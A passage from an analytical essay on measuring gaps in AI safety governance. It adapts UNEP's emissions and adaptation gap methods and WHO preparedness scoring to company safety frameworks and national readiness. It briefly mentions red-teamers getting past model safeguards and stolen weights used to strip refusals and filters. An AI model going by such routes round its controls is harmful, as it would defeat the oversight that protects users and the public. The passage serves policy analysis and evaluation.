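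Readers would learn little about safety from the table, though. A company keeps its promise about auditors by signing a contract, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies have promised only to "aim" for the board review. They will also write the minimum standards themselves. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls are meant to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". One company's standards could require a human to approve every action outside a test environment and another's only a monthly look at the logs, and both companies would count as having kept the promise if the standards were in place by 31 January.

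Some promises depend on what competitors do. Karnofsky suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause, which frees a developer from its promise if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. Some climate pledges similarly depend on other countries' efforts. An assessor could treat escape clauses as UNEP treats those pledges, by calculating the pledged level twice, once assuming that no developer invokes its clause and once assuming that every developer does. A large difference between the two results would show that the promised safeguards depended heavily on everyone keeping their promises.

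Some governments have begun to give company promises legal force. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, SB 53, that requires every large developer of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, contains a similar requirement. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. At the Seoul summit, Yoshua Bengio had welcomed the companies' promises but told reporters that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Where such a law applies, a measured gap between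 a company's framework and its conduct may also be a legal violation.

### The gap to an outside standard

An assessor can also compare a company's safeguards with what somebody else thinks it should have, whatever the company has promised. Working at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues adapted risk management from aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI. They wrote 65 criteria and applied them to the published frameworks of twelve companies. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a percentage score, the passages that supported it, their reasons and a suggested improvement. They then weighted the criteria and combined the scores.

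Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what they call the peer ceiling, which is the total a company would get if it matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion. The peer ceiling was 54 per cent.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
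| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment: safeguards and their monitoring | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification: finding possible risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation: setting and testing limits | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The median company is 82 points short of the full standard but only 36 short of the peer ceiling, and for Anthropic the figures are 66 and 20. The smaller gap is harder to dismiss because it includes only practices that some developer has already committed to. For example, the median score for having a senior officer responsible for risk is zero. If a company objects that it is too early to appoint one, an assessor can reply that Anthropic documents something similar in detail.

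But the peer ceiling measures customary practice, which can be inadequate across a whole industry. If Anthropic dropped its best commitments, the ceiling would fall and some competitors would appear closer to it without having improved. UNEP's benchmark has a similar weakness because it depends partly on how many power plants companies plan to build. The full standard doesn't change with companies' commitments, but its justification comes from other industries. Aviation regulators learned what to require from decades of accidents, whereas AI developers are preparing for dangers that have mostly not occurred yet. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Nobody knows whether a company scoring 100 per cent would be safe, or whether 60 per cent would be enough.

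Their most revealing result for a gap report is that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the largest risk it is prepared to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The sceptic's complaint that the world has not set a tolerable level of AI risk therefore applies to individual companies too. If a developer set one, outsiders could ask it to show that its safeguards met that level, and could see if it later raised the figure.

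Such changes are hard to see at present. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a record of its changes with reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a retreat from a change few people would object to, such as replacing a useless test. An assessor can publish the gap to the old promise beside the gap to the new one, as UNEP did when it changed its benchmark in 2026. If a developer promised five safeguards, has four and then deletes the missing one from its framework, the gap is zero under the new text but still one under the old.

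The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader and relies more on judgement. Stelling and colleagues say it uses 33 indicators in six domains and goes beyond the published frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic led in five of the six domains, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole failed on existential threats. Krishan adds that companies had reversed earlier bans on military use and abandoned red lines.

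Anthropic thus came first in all three assessments, although they used different methods. This agreement is some evidence that the assessors are measuring something real. But it is agreement about a ranking, which a customer can use to find the developer with the best safeguards but a government can't use to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. On that question, the results of all three assessments are discouraging: a B-, a third of the available points and an industry-wide failure on the gravest risks.

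The index also shows that the two kinds of gap can differ widely for one company. Krishan reports that the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, an assessor comparing Anthropic with its own rules would record no gap, while the reviewers, using a different standard, saw a serious one.

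### A worked example: the ability to carry out cyberattacks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a convenient example. As Karnofsky described the beta version, which OpenAI has since updated, the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, both before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. A model rated high or above before safeguards also needed stronger protection for its weights.

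Applied to cyberattacks, the rules lead to these requirements:

| Rating before safeguards | To continue development | To release the model |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| High | Secure the weights | Secure the weights and reduce the risk to medium |
| Critical | Secure the weights and reduce the risk to high | Secure the weights and reduce the risk to medium |

Suppose a developer rates a model high-risk and wants to release it. The framework requires the developer to reduce the risk to medium and secure the model's weights. The developer reports that it has done both, reducing the risk by training the model to refuse and adding filters. Outside testers have tried and failed to get past the filters, but nobody outside the company has examined the security of the weights.

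| | Risk reduced to medium | Weights secured |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Yes | Yes |
| Reported by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Checked by outsiders | Yes | No |

The gap is zero if an assessor accepts the developer's word, but outside evidence leaves one of the two safeguards unproven. The assessor should publish both results, because the difference between them shows how much a reader has to take on trust.

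However, calling this model 50 per cent verified would be a mistake. A thief who copied the weights could also remove the refusals and run the model without the filters, so the safeguard that outsiders checked would prevent misuse only by ordinary customers. Karnofsky makes the same point about security, where one weakness can undo many good practices. Unlike cuts in emissions, safeguards depend on one another, so an assessor should list the missing ones instead of averaging scores across all of them.

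Outside checks on AI have begun, as the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 shows. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited the model to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess its capabilities, then opened it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes both cases.

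The assessment of GPT-5.6 was an outside check on the "if" in the example, because it gave somebody other than the developer a chance to judge how dangerous the model was before the public could use it. That is valuable because a developer that underestimates how dangerous its model is escapes the requirements altogether. But a capability assessment doesn't show whether the filters work or the weights are secure, which takes a separate attempt to defeat those protections. The limit on access was also a strong safeguard, but it came from a government request and ended with the public release, so an assessor who counted it in June would have had to remove it in July.

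### What governments have promised

Germany's climate pledge, a cut of 65 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030, has a quantity, a date and an owner. If any of the three is missing, nobody can measure a gap against the promise or say who has failed to keep it. The table applies this test to some of what governments have agreed or enacted on AI.

| Promise or rule | Quantity | Date | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
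| Bletchley summit, 2023: special concern about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology | None | None | None |
| Seoul summit, 2024: work together to identify thresholds for severe risks | No threshold values | No deadline for adopting them | 27 nations and the EU jointly |
| Seoul summit, 2024: support a scientific report on advanced AI | One report | Interim version in May 2024 | Yoshua Bengio, as its leader |
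| EU code of practice, 2025: report serious incidents | Within 2 days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | Published July 2025 | Each company that signs |
| California's SB 53, 2025: report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | In force since 1 January 2026 | Each large developer |

Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists an agreement to work together on thresholds among the summit's outcomes. This is the outcome that matters most for a gap report. Agreed thresholds would set the conditions that trigger every developer's commitments, and companies could no longer choose their own. But 28 parties share the task, and a promise to work together is hard to break. An assessor could report that governments have no common thresholds yet,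 but not that any particular government is late.

The pledge to support a scientific report has fared better. Governments agreed to back a definite product with a named leader, and Bengio and his colleagues have now produced two editions. Promises to study a problem are among the easiest to keep, since they cost little and restrict nobody. They don't directly narrow the safeguards gap, but without them assessors would have less evidence for setting a required level.

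The rules with exact numbers all bind companies. An assessor could count how many serious incidents a developer reported on time, but that would measure the government's performance only indirectly. The most useful measure of governments themselves may be whether they require safety frameworks at all, as California, New York and the European Union do in some form.

China is harder to classify. It requires security assessments before companies release generative AI services to the public, and its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues judge that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks and if-then policies. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised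 in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. An assessor who looked only for laws like California's would miss these rules and promises, but counting every promise to test would treat a check for political content as equal to a check for help with biological weapons.

A wider review from 2026 reached a similar conclusion. Its author scored 21 governance instruments, from the EU AI Act to company policies, on how well they covered 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a mention, 2 specific provisions and 3 provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and no voluntary policy scored 3 on any risk. Only about 2 per cent of the scores for broad areas of risk reached 3, nearly all of them for EU laws.

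The scores are one person's, and their average is a poor measure of the gap. If one treaty covered a risk perfectly, scoring 3, and the other 20 instruments did not mention it, the average for that risk would be 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, even though the world would have all the rules it needed. The best score for each risk would be more informative, provided that the instrument applied to the developers who mattered. The finding that enforcement is scarce is more reliable, because it does not depend on averaging.

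### Modest promises

Measuring companies against their own promises can reward those that promise little. Suppose an outside standard requires twelve safeguards. One company promises ten and has eight of them in place. Another promises three and has all three.

| | Required | Promised | In place | Implementation gap | Ambition gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
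| Company B | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A newspaper that printed only the implementation gap would make company B look good, even though it has fewer than half as many safeguards as company A. The remedy is to rate both promises and practice against an outside benchmark, as the Climate Action Tracker does with countries. The promise then serves only to divide the total gap into the part the company has acknowledged and the part it has not.

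Laws that punish broken promises can make the problem worse, because they give companies a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a developer up to a million dollars each time the developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. Many frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points where a company would have to pause development, which makes violations hard to prove.

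An assessor can stop vague drafting from improving a company's result by giving no credit for such phrases. The assessor would class each commitment as kept, broken or untestable, and count an untestable one towards the ambition gap as if the company had not made it. Suppose that four of company A's ten promises were untestable, and that two of these four were among the eight safeguards it had in place. Its pledged level would fall to six, and its ambition gap would rise from two to six. Its implementation gap would be minus two, because it has all six of the safeguards it clearly promised and two more. The total gap would still be four.

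Legislators can also prescribe what a framework must contain. Under the EU code of practice, a developer must define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. It must also estimate when its models might go beyond the highest tier they have reached. The developer has to set these thresholds but can still make them lenient.

### From documents to practice

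A good framework does not prove that a company behaves well. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written and acknowledged that the companies' actual practice might differ. In 2026 an incident involving OpenAI's models led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and prompted much of the pressure for the White House Accord. According to a New York Times report cited by Duball, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier, and executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without the proper security checks. An assessor could not have learned this from the company's published policies.

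A score based on documents can also exaggerate the gap, because a company may have good security that it does not describe in public, either to avoid helping attackers or because it never wrote a framework. The safest interpretation is that such scores measure what a company has committed to, which is worth knowing because people can hold the company to it later.

Better evidence is available, but its strength varies. A company's statement that a safeguard exists is the weakest. An auditor's report is stronger if the auditor can see internal records and publish unwelcome findings, and weaker if the company chooses what to show. The six signatories have promised to hire auditors, who will be working for the companies they examine. Incident reports show what happened when a safeguard failed. Short deadlines in California and the EU, and New York's 72-hour limit, leave companies less time to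 make their account look better. But a low number of reports can mean either that little went wrong or that nobody noticed, and regulators need enough staff to investigate which is true.

The most direct evidence about a safeguard comes from trying to defeat it. In red teaming, testers try to make a model do what its developer has promised to prevent, and certify the safeguard only if they cannot. This is the closest AI equivalent to measuring emissions at the chimney. Karnofsky cites the UK's AI Safety Institute, which showed in 2024 how easily testers could get past the safeguards of models then on the market, regardless of what developers had written about them.

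UNEP can estimate a country's emissions without its government's help, but assessors of AI safeguards can do only part of their work independently. Anyone with an account can test how often a released model will assist with a cyberattack and publish the results. To find out how well a company protects its model weights, or how it controls a model that only its own staff can use, assessors need the company to give them access.

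## The case for measuring national capacity to govern AI

To check how well a company protects its model weights, a regulator needs staff who know what to look for, as well as access to the company's systems. The need for such staff suggests a report on the capacity gap, in which assessors would judge whether each country has enough staff, money and other means to govern AI, whatever its policy goals.

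Governments with very different hopes and fears about AI could accept a measure of national capacity to govern it. One may worry about engineered pandemics while another mainly wants a chatbot that gives sound medical advice in its own languages, but both need officials who can test a model before people rely on it. If the same capacities serve almost any goal, assessors can report a shortfall in them before governments agree on a goal. Assessors already do something like this for climate adaptation and epidemic preparedness.

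### Money for adapting to climate change

UNEP publishes an Adaptation Gap Report every year alongside the Emissions Gap Report. Adaptation means adjusting to a changing climate, for example by building sea walls, growing drought-resistant crops or warning people about heatwaves. A sea wall in Bangladesh does not help a farmer in Kenya, and these measures have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, so how well a country has adapted cannot be measured with a single number.

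UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* defines the adaptation gap as the difference between the adaptation carried out and a goal set by society, which depends largely on how much climate damage people will tolerate. Governments have not agreed on a figure for tolerable damage, so UNEP tracks plans, projects and money instead. Its best-known number is the adaptation finance gap, which is the money developing countries need for adaptation each year minus the public money they receive for it from developed countries.

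UNEP estimated the need in two ways for the 2025 report:

- **Models.** Analysts used separate models for coasts, river floods, infrastructure, agriculture, health and several other sectors. Each model estimates the extra cost that climate change imposes, beyond what countries would have spent anyway. The costs add up to about $310 billion a year by 2035, in 2023 prices.
- **Countries' own plans.** By July 2025, 97 developing countries had told the UN what their adaptation plans would cost. Analysts used a statistical regression to extend these figures to all 155 developing countries, which gave $365 billion a year.

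The two central estimates are fairly close, but the second has a range of $144 billion to $1,032 billion, and UNEP describes the range around the first as very large too. Much of the uncertainty comes from the lack of an agreed goal. A government could build flood defences until another dollar spent on them saves less than a dollar of damage, keep flood risk at today's level, or try to prevent all damage. UNEP found that this choice affects costs in 2035 much more than the choice between most warming scenarios, which typically changes them by less than 10 per cent. Analysts therefore have to choose a goal provisionally to estimate the costs, even though people still disagree about what the goal should be.

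Countries' stated needs also depend on how ambitiously they plan. The poorest countries reported needs averaging $31 per person a year, against $273 in the richest developing countries, although the poorest would have to spend a larger share of their national income. Richer countries have more property to protect, which explains some of the difference. But a poor country that doubts it will get a large sum may also ask for less, and an assessor who relies on that request will understate what the country needs.

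The 2026 report, whose title allAfrica (2026) gives as *Ready? Not*, came out on 4 November. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) gives the report's main figures. The table compares them with the previous year's. The last two entries for 2026 are calculated from the first two.

| US$ billion a year, except the last row | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Need by 2035 | 310–365 | about 305 |
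| Public finance from developed countries | 26 (in 2023) | 28.2–31.7 (in 2024) |
| Finance gap | 284–339 | about 273–277 |
| Need as a multiple of finance | 12–14 | about 10–11 |

The gap looks at least $7 billion smaller, but UNEP estimated that finance rose by only $1 billion from 2023 to 2024. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in prices, data or methods. Such changes raised UNEP's modelled cost from $215 billion in the 2023 report to $310 billion in the 2025 report. Inflation accounts for $24 billion of the increase, moving the target year from 2030 to 2035 for $9 billion, and updated models and climate projections for the remaining $62 billion. UNEP says that changing methods make it difficult to follow the gap over time.

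The report also includes a pledged level of finance. At the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. According to Global Issues, this would provide $85–120 billion a year and cover 20–29 per cent of needs after inflation. An ambition gap of 71–80 per cent of needs would remain even if donors delivered everything. UNEP can therefore compare current, promised and needed finance, as it does with emissions, even though adaptation has no agreed end goal.

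The subtraction is less straightforward than the one for emissions, though. Countries' stated needs include costs they will cover themselves, but UNEP leaves domestic spending out of the finance it counts. Countries said they would pay for about 5 per cent of their needs themselves and that 45 per cent depended on foreign support, but they did not specify who should pay for the other half. If governments are already paying for some of that half, the published gap is too large. On the other hand, UNEP counts loans at face value, although recipients have to repay them, and debt made up 58 per cent of the finance in 2022 and 2023. A gap based on grants alone would be larger.

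The adaptation finance gap does not measure how well the money protects people. In countries' progress reports under the Paris Agreement, nearly three quarters of the information on results was about direct outputs, such as training courses and risk assessments. Only 12 per cent was about effects on resilience, such as better harvests or more reliable water supplies. UNEP concluded that not enough can yet be said about whether adaptation measures are effective or adequate.

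### Readiness for epidemics

The World Health Organization (WHO) measures means more directly, by assessing what a country is able to do. It starts from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that requires 196 countries to maintain core capacities for detecting, reporting and responding to health emergencies. The treaty does not set a maximum number of deaths. Governments did not need to agree on how many outbreaks or deaths to accept before agreeing that every country should be able to spot an outbreak.

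Since 2016 WHO has offered countries a Joint External Evaluation. A country volunteers and first assesses itself. A team of outside experts then visits for about a week, goes through the evidence with national officials, agrees on the scores with them and recommends priorities. The third edition of the evaluation, from 2022, has 56 indicators in 19 areas, including laboratories, surveillance, immunisation and emergency management. Each indicator has a scale from 1 to 5:

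| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No capacity |
| 2 | Limited capacity |
| 3 | Developed capacity |
| 4 | Demonstrated capacity |
| 5 | Sustainable capacity |

A country gets a score only if it meets all the requirements for that score and every lower one. An excellent laboratory therefore cannot make up for a missing system for sending it samples, at least when both fall under the same indicator.

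Some of WHO's benchmarks are precise enough to calculate a gap by subtraction. The first edition of the evaluation set a target of one trained field epidemiologist, a specialist who investigates outbreaks where they occur, for every 200,000 people. A country of 20 million would need 100. If it had 35, its capacity gap would be 65 people, and its finance ministry could work out the cost of training them.

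That target came from public health specialists who had long experience of outbreaks and knew roughly how much work one epidemiologist could do. Nobody has comparable experience of AI emergencies. An assessor could decide that a country needs one AI specialist for every million people, but would struggle to explain why not one for every 100,000. WHO's evaluators can also question officials and inspect laboratories, whereas most comparisons of AI governance rely on what countries have published.

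### A study of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the most detailed comparison of this kind for advanced AI in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. Contributors included companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and organisations outside China such as SaferAI and the British Standards Institution. Some contributors therefore have an interest in how strictly governments regulate AI, but readers can use the published criteria to check how the researchers reached their judgements.

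The study defines readiness as how prepared a country is to deal with the risks of frontier AI, leaving out military uses. Its framework covers six areas, from institutions and technical testing to incident response and international cooperation. The researchers divided these into 22 indicators and the indicators into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.

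For each answer, the researchers recorded who had published the evidence, when and where. Laws and institutions counted if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations counted if they had taken place since the start of 2024. Rules had to mention AI explicitly, so a general data protection law did not count. EU laws that apply directly in member states counted for France, Germany and Italy. The researchers did not treat a rule alone as proof of enforcement.

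The researchers then placed each country in one of five tiers for each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The table shows the conditions for incident reporting.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Everything in tier A and a formal way to share incident information, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to incidents listed in public databases |
| A | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and published records of how authorities handled actual incidents |
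| B | A channel, a duty or a formal way to share information; or both published records and an official response to listed incidents |
| C | Published records or an official response to listed incidents |
| D | None of these |

The researchers gave priority to evidence that a system works over further rules on paper, so a country can land in a higher tier with fewer yeses. A country with only a reporting channel, a legal duty and published records of real incidents would get three yeses and land in tier A. A country that also had a way to share information and coverage of near misses, but had published nothing about any real incident, would get four yeses and land in tier B.

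They treated tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows, for some of the indicators, how many of the 24 countries reached either tier.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international governance and shared evaluations | 14 |
| Safety research and risk assessment | 11 |
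| Disclosure and transparency reports | 10 |
| Government's own resources and oversight for AI | 7 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting | 6 |
| Registering and auditing AI systems | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |
| Governance of data, supply chains and open models | 5 |

Countries do best at writing standards, monitoring risks and joining international bodies. Far fewer can show that they find out about incidents, keep track of the systems in use or stop a dangerous one. If tier A is the required level for incident reporting, 18 of the 24 countries fall short. The same pattern appears across whole areas, where the share of assessments in the top two tiers ranges from 51 per cent for institutions to 27 per cent for accountability.

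However, some of the contrast comes from the criteria. A country reaches tier A for standards if it has published national AI standards, takes part in the main international committee on AI standards and has one further element, such as a plan for future standards. Adopting an international standard word for word meets the first condition. For deployment controls, tier A requires evidence that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with strong legal powers but no occasion to use them can't rise above tier B.

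The stricter test is defensible because nobody knows whether an unused power will work. But it means the count of five countries reflects where trouble has occurred as well as where governments are prepared. The same problem affects incident reporting, because a regulator with no incidents to handle has no records to publish. An assessor could avoid this problem by accepting a realistic exercise in place of a real case.

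### Readiness and the means behind it

The yes-or-no questions also don't measure how much capacity a country has. One is whether the government has published a dedicated budget or funding programme for AI governance, and the answer would be yes whether the budget was $100,000 or $100 million. Another is whether civil servants can take a training programme on AI, not how many have completed it. UNEP's finance gap is uncertain, but it gives a donor a rough idea of how much money is missing. The tiers show a donor which arrangements a country lacks, but not what they would cost.

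Some of the capacity the study records lies outside government. A country reaches tier A on the adversarial testing indicator if its domestic institutions have published results from both attempts to defeat the safeguards of specific models and evaluations of whole systems or AI agents. The study's sources include companies' documentation of their own models. A country could therefore do well because a capable developer is based there, even if its regulator has nobody who can repeat the developer's tests. Company safeguards matter, but a report on the capacity to govern should count a regulator's testers separately from those of the companies it regulates.

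The comparison between income groups is harder to interpret because the sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and only three from the two lower groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). High-income countries were readier overall. The upper-middle-income countries and the three poorest countries had similar, substantially lower overall readiness, although the three poorest were weaker at technical testing and at assigning responsibility for harm. The World Internet Conference stresses that income does not fully explain the differences, since countries with similar overall readiness have different strengths.

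Three countries are too few to represent the poorer half of the world, especially since one is India, whose technology industry is far larger than those of the other two. The researchers also chose countries partly because enough public information was available. Countries that publish little may be less prepared than those in the sample, or just less open, and the study cannot distinguish between the two. The researchers warn that a "No" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, and they do not extend their findings to other countries.

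They also reject using their results as a ranking. They do not combine the tiers into country scores, and they list countries alphabetically within each income group. Readers could still convert the tiers into points and rank countries, but the ranking would be misleading because the tiers have no common scale. Moving from B to A on deployment controls may take a national law and a court case, while the same step on standards may take one committee membership.

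Above all, the study measures readiness rather than pledges. It records whether organisations in a country have signed safety commitments, but not what level of capacity the government has promised to reach. With tier A as the required level, an assessor could calculate a total gap for each indicator but couldn't divide it into an ambition gap and an implementation gap. Separating the two would require national plans with dates, such as a promise to have a working incident reporting system by 2028. There is a precedent in climate adaptation, where UNEP found that 172 of 197 countries had a national plan, strategy or policy, though 36 of them had let theirs become outdated.

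### Computing power, expertise and money

The UN's scientific panel on AI has described the imbalance in resources between countries but has not expressed it as a gap. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025 to give governments evidence without prescribing policy, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent.

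Those figures show how computing power is divided among countries, not whether any country has too little. If the United States dismantled half its supercomputers, other countries' shares would rise, but they could test no more models than before. To measure a capacity gap, an assessor would have to estimate how much computing power a regulator needs for its work, which is much less than a company needs to train a leading model. A small country may not need its own supercomputer if it can rent time on one.

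Expertise may be the more serious constraint. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. It also described the institutions that would assess models independently as "embryonic" and evaluation methods as underdeveloped. Hiring more people would not fully solve the problem, because even a well-staffed regulator would have to work with unreliable tests.

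The panel's executive summary calls for sustained investment in countries' capacity to shape, evaluate and deploy AI but does not estimate its cost. The closest UN figure is the $3 billion target that Secretary-General António Guterres gave in February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, for a proposed global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. This is a fundraising target for skills, data and affordable computing power, which countries need to use and develop AI as well as to govern it. Subtracting current aid from $3 billion would therefore give the fund's shortfall rather than the gap in countries' capacity to govern AI.

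A proper estimate could follow UNEP's two methods. Governments could cost their own plans for AI governance, and analysts could separately cost a standard set of capacities. Suppose analysts judged that a country needed 25 specialists to test models and investigate incidents, at $100,000 each a year, or $2.5 million in total. Forty such countries would need 1,000 specialists, at $100 million a year. If they already employed 200, the gap would be 800 specialists and $80 million a year.

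But countries can share the results of AI tests much more easily than they can share a sea wall. If the 40 countries set up a joint institute with 100 specialists, and each kept five people at home to interpret its findings and deal with local problems, they would need only 300 in total. With the same 200 specialists already in place, the gap would shrink from 800 to 100. Adding up national gaps without allowing for cooperation would therefore greatly exaggerate the shortage. A joint institute helps only governments that trust it, however, and a country that suspects its neighbours may want its own testers. The capacity needed therefore depends on political relations as well as on the technology.

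The capacity a government needs depends on its goals, which weakens the claim that capacity can be measured without first agreeing on goals. A government that wants only to use foreign models safely in its hospitals needs fewer specialists than one that wants to be able to stop a dangerous model before its release. Assessors could publish two or three levels of capacity, each for a stated purpose, much as UNEP publishes separate emissions gaps for 1.5°C and 2°C. Few governments would object much to the lowest level, which might include one official contact for serious AI incidents in every country.

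### How a readiness index fared in the pandemic

People who measure national capacity assume that countries with more of it will do better in a crisis. COVID-19 was an unusually clear test of this assumption. In October 2019, about two months before the first reports of the disease, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Their researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries and combined the answers into a score out of 100. The average score was 40.2. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second.

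| Country | Score in 2019 | Rank | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 2 | More than 1,000 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 35 | About 5 |
| Vietnam | 49.1 | 50 | Fewer than 1 |

Four countries are too few to judge the index by, and others would make it look better. Thailand, for example, ranked sixth and reported fewer than one death per million in 2020. But broader comparisons were also discouraging. In 2020 Enoch Abbey and colleagues ranked member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, by their cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, adjusted to make the countries comparable. They found that the index had overestimated the preparedness of some high-scoring countries and underestimated that of some lower-scoring ones. The same year, Najmul Haider and colleagues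 reported that neither the index nor WHO's Joint External Evaluation scores correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died of it.

These early studies had a serious weakness, because a country that is good at detecting disease also records more of its deaths. If two countries each lose 1,000 people, and the better-prepared one records 90 per cent of the deaths while the other records 30 per cent, the better-prepared country appears to have three times the death toll. Rich countries, which tend to score well, also have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

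In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators estimated infections in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, including infections that official counts missed, and adjusted infection and fatality rates for factors such as age. They still found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either rate. Trust was a better predictor. Countries where people trusted their government and one another tended to have fewer infections. The researchers calculated that the world might have had about 13 per cent fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40 per cent fewer with at least Denmark's level of trust between people. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries can't prove.

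A later study, by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues in 2023, was more favourable to the index, which some of them had helped create. It used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, so the count didn't depend on whether a doctor recorded COVID-19 as the cause. The researchers compared each country's excess deaths with the number expected for its age structure and accounted for national income. They found lower mortality in countries with higher scores. But the result held only with estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and not with those from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths.

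On balance, the evidence shows that a country's preparedness score was a poor guide to how many of its people would die. It does not show that preparedness was useless, but any benefit was so small or uncertain that finding it depended on the choice of data.

The index's makers replied that they had measured the tools countries had, and could not have predicted whether leaders would use them. They had warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first overall that year but 175th for access to healthcare. In the second edition, in 2021, it came first again but received the lowest possible score for public confidence in its government.

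The distinction between having a capacity and using it is fair. A country that uses half of its 80 units of capacity has 40 in use, while a country that uses 90 per cent of its 50 units has 45. But the reply also makes the index hard to prove wrong, because its makers can blame any bad outcome in a high-scoring country on its leaders. The single ranking also made weaknesses easy to miss. The detailed scores showed weak healthcare access, but an American official who saw only that the country ranked first had little reason to look for it.

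The lesson applies even more strongly to AI because nobody has yet tested a readiness score against a major emergency. The 24-country study gives no overall ranking, which removes one source of false confidence. But it draws on public documents, as the Global Health Security Index did, and may miss some factors that mattered in the pandemic, such as whether ministers listen to their experts and whether the public believes them.

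Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. WHO's monitoring framework includes simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies, alongside the external evaluations. The World Internet Conference study covers whether a country has held exercises with AI scenarios, but not how well it performed. An assessor could give a regulator a model with a hidden fault and measure how long its staff take to find the fault, warn other countries and get the model withdrawn. If the agreed standard were 48 hours and the regulator took nine days, the gap would be seven days.

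## Whether AI indicators can be combined into one gap

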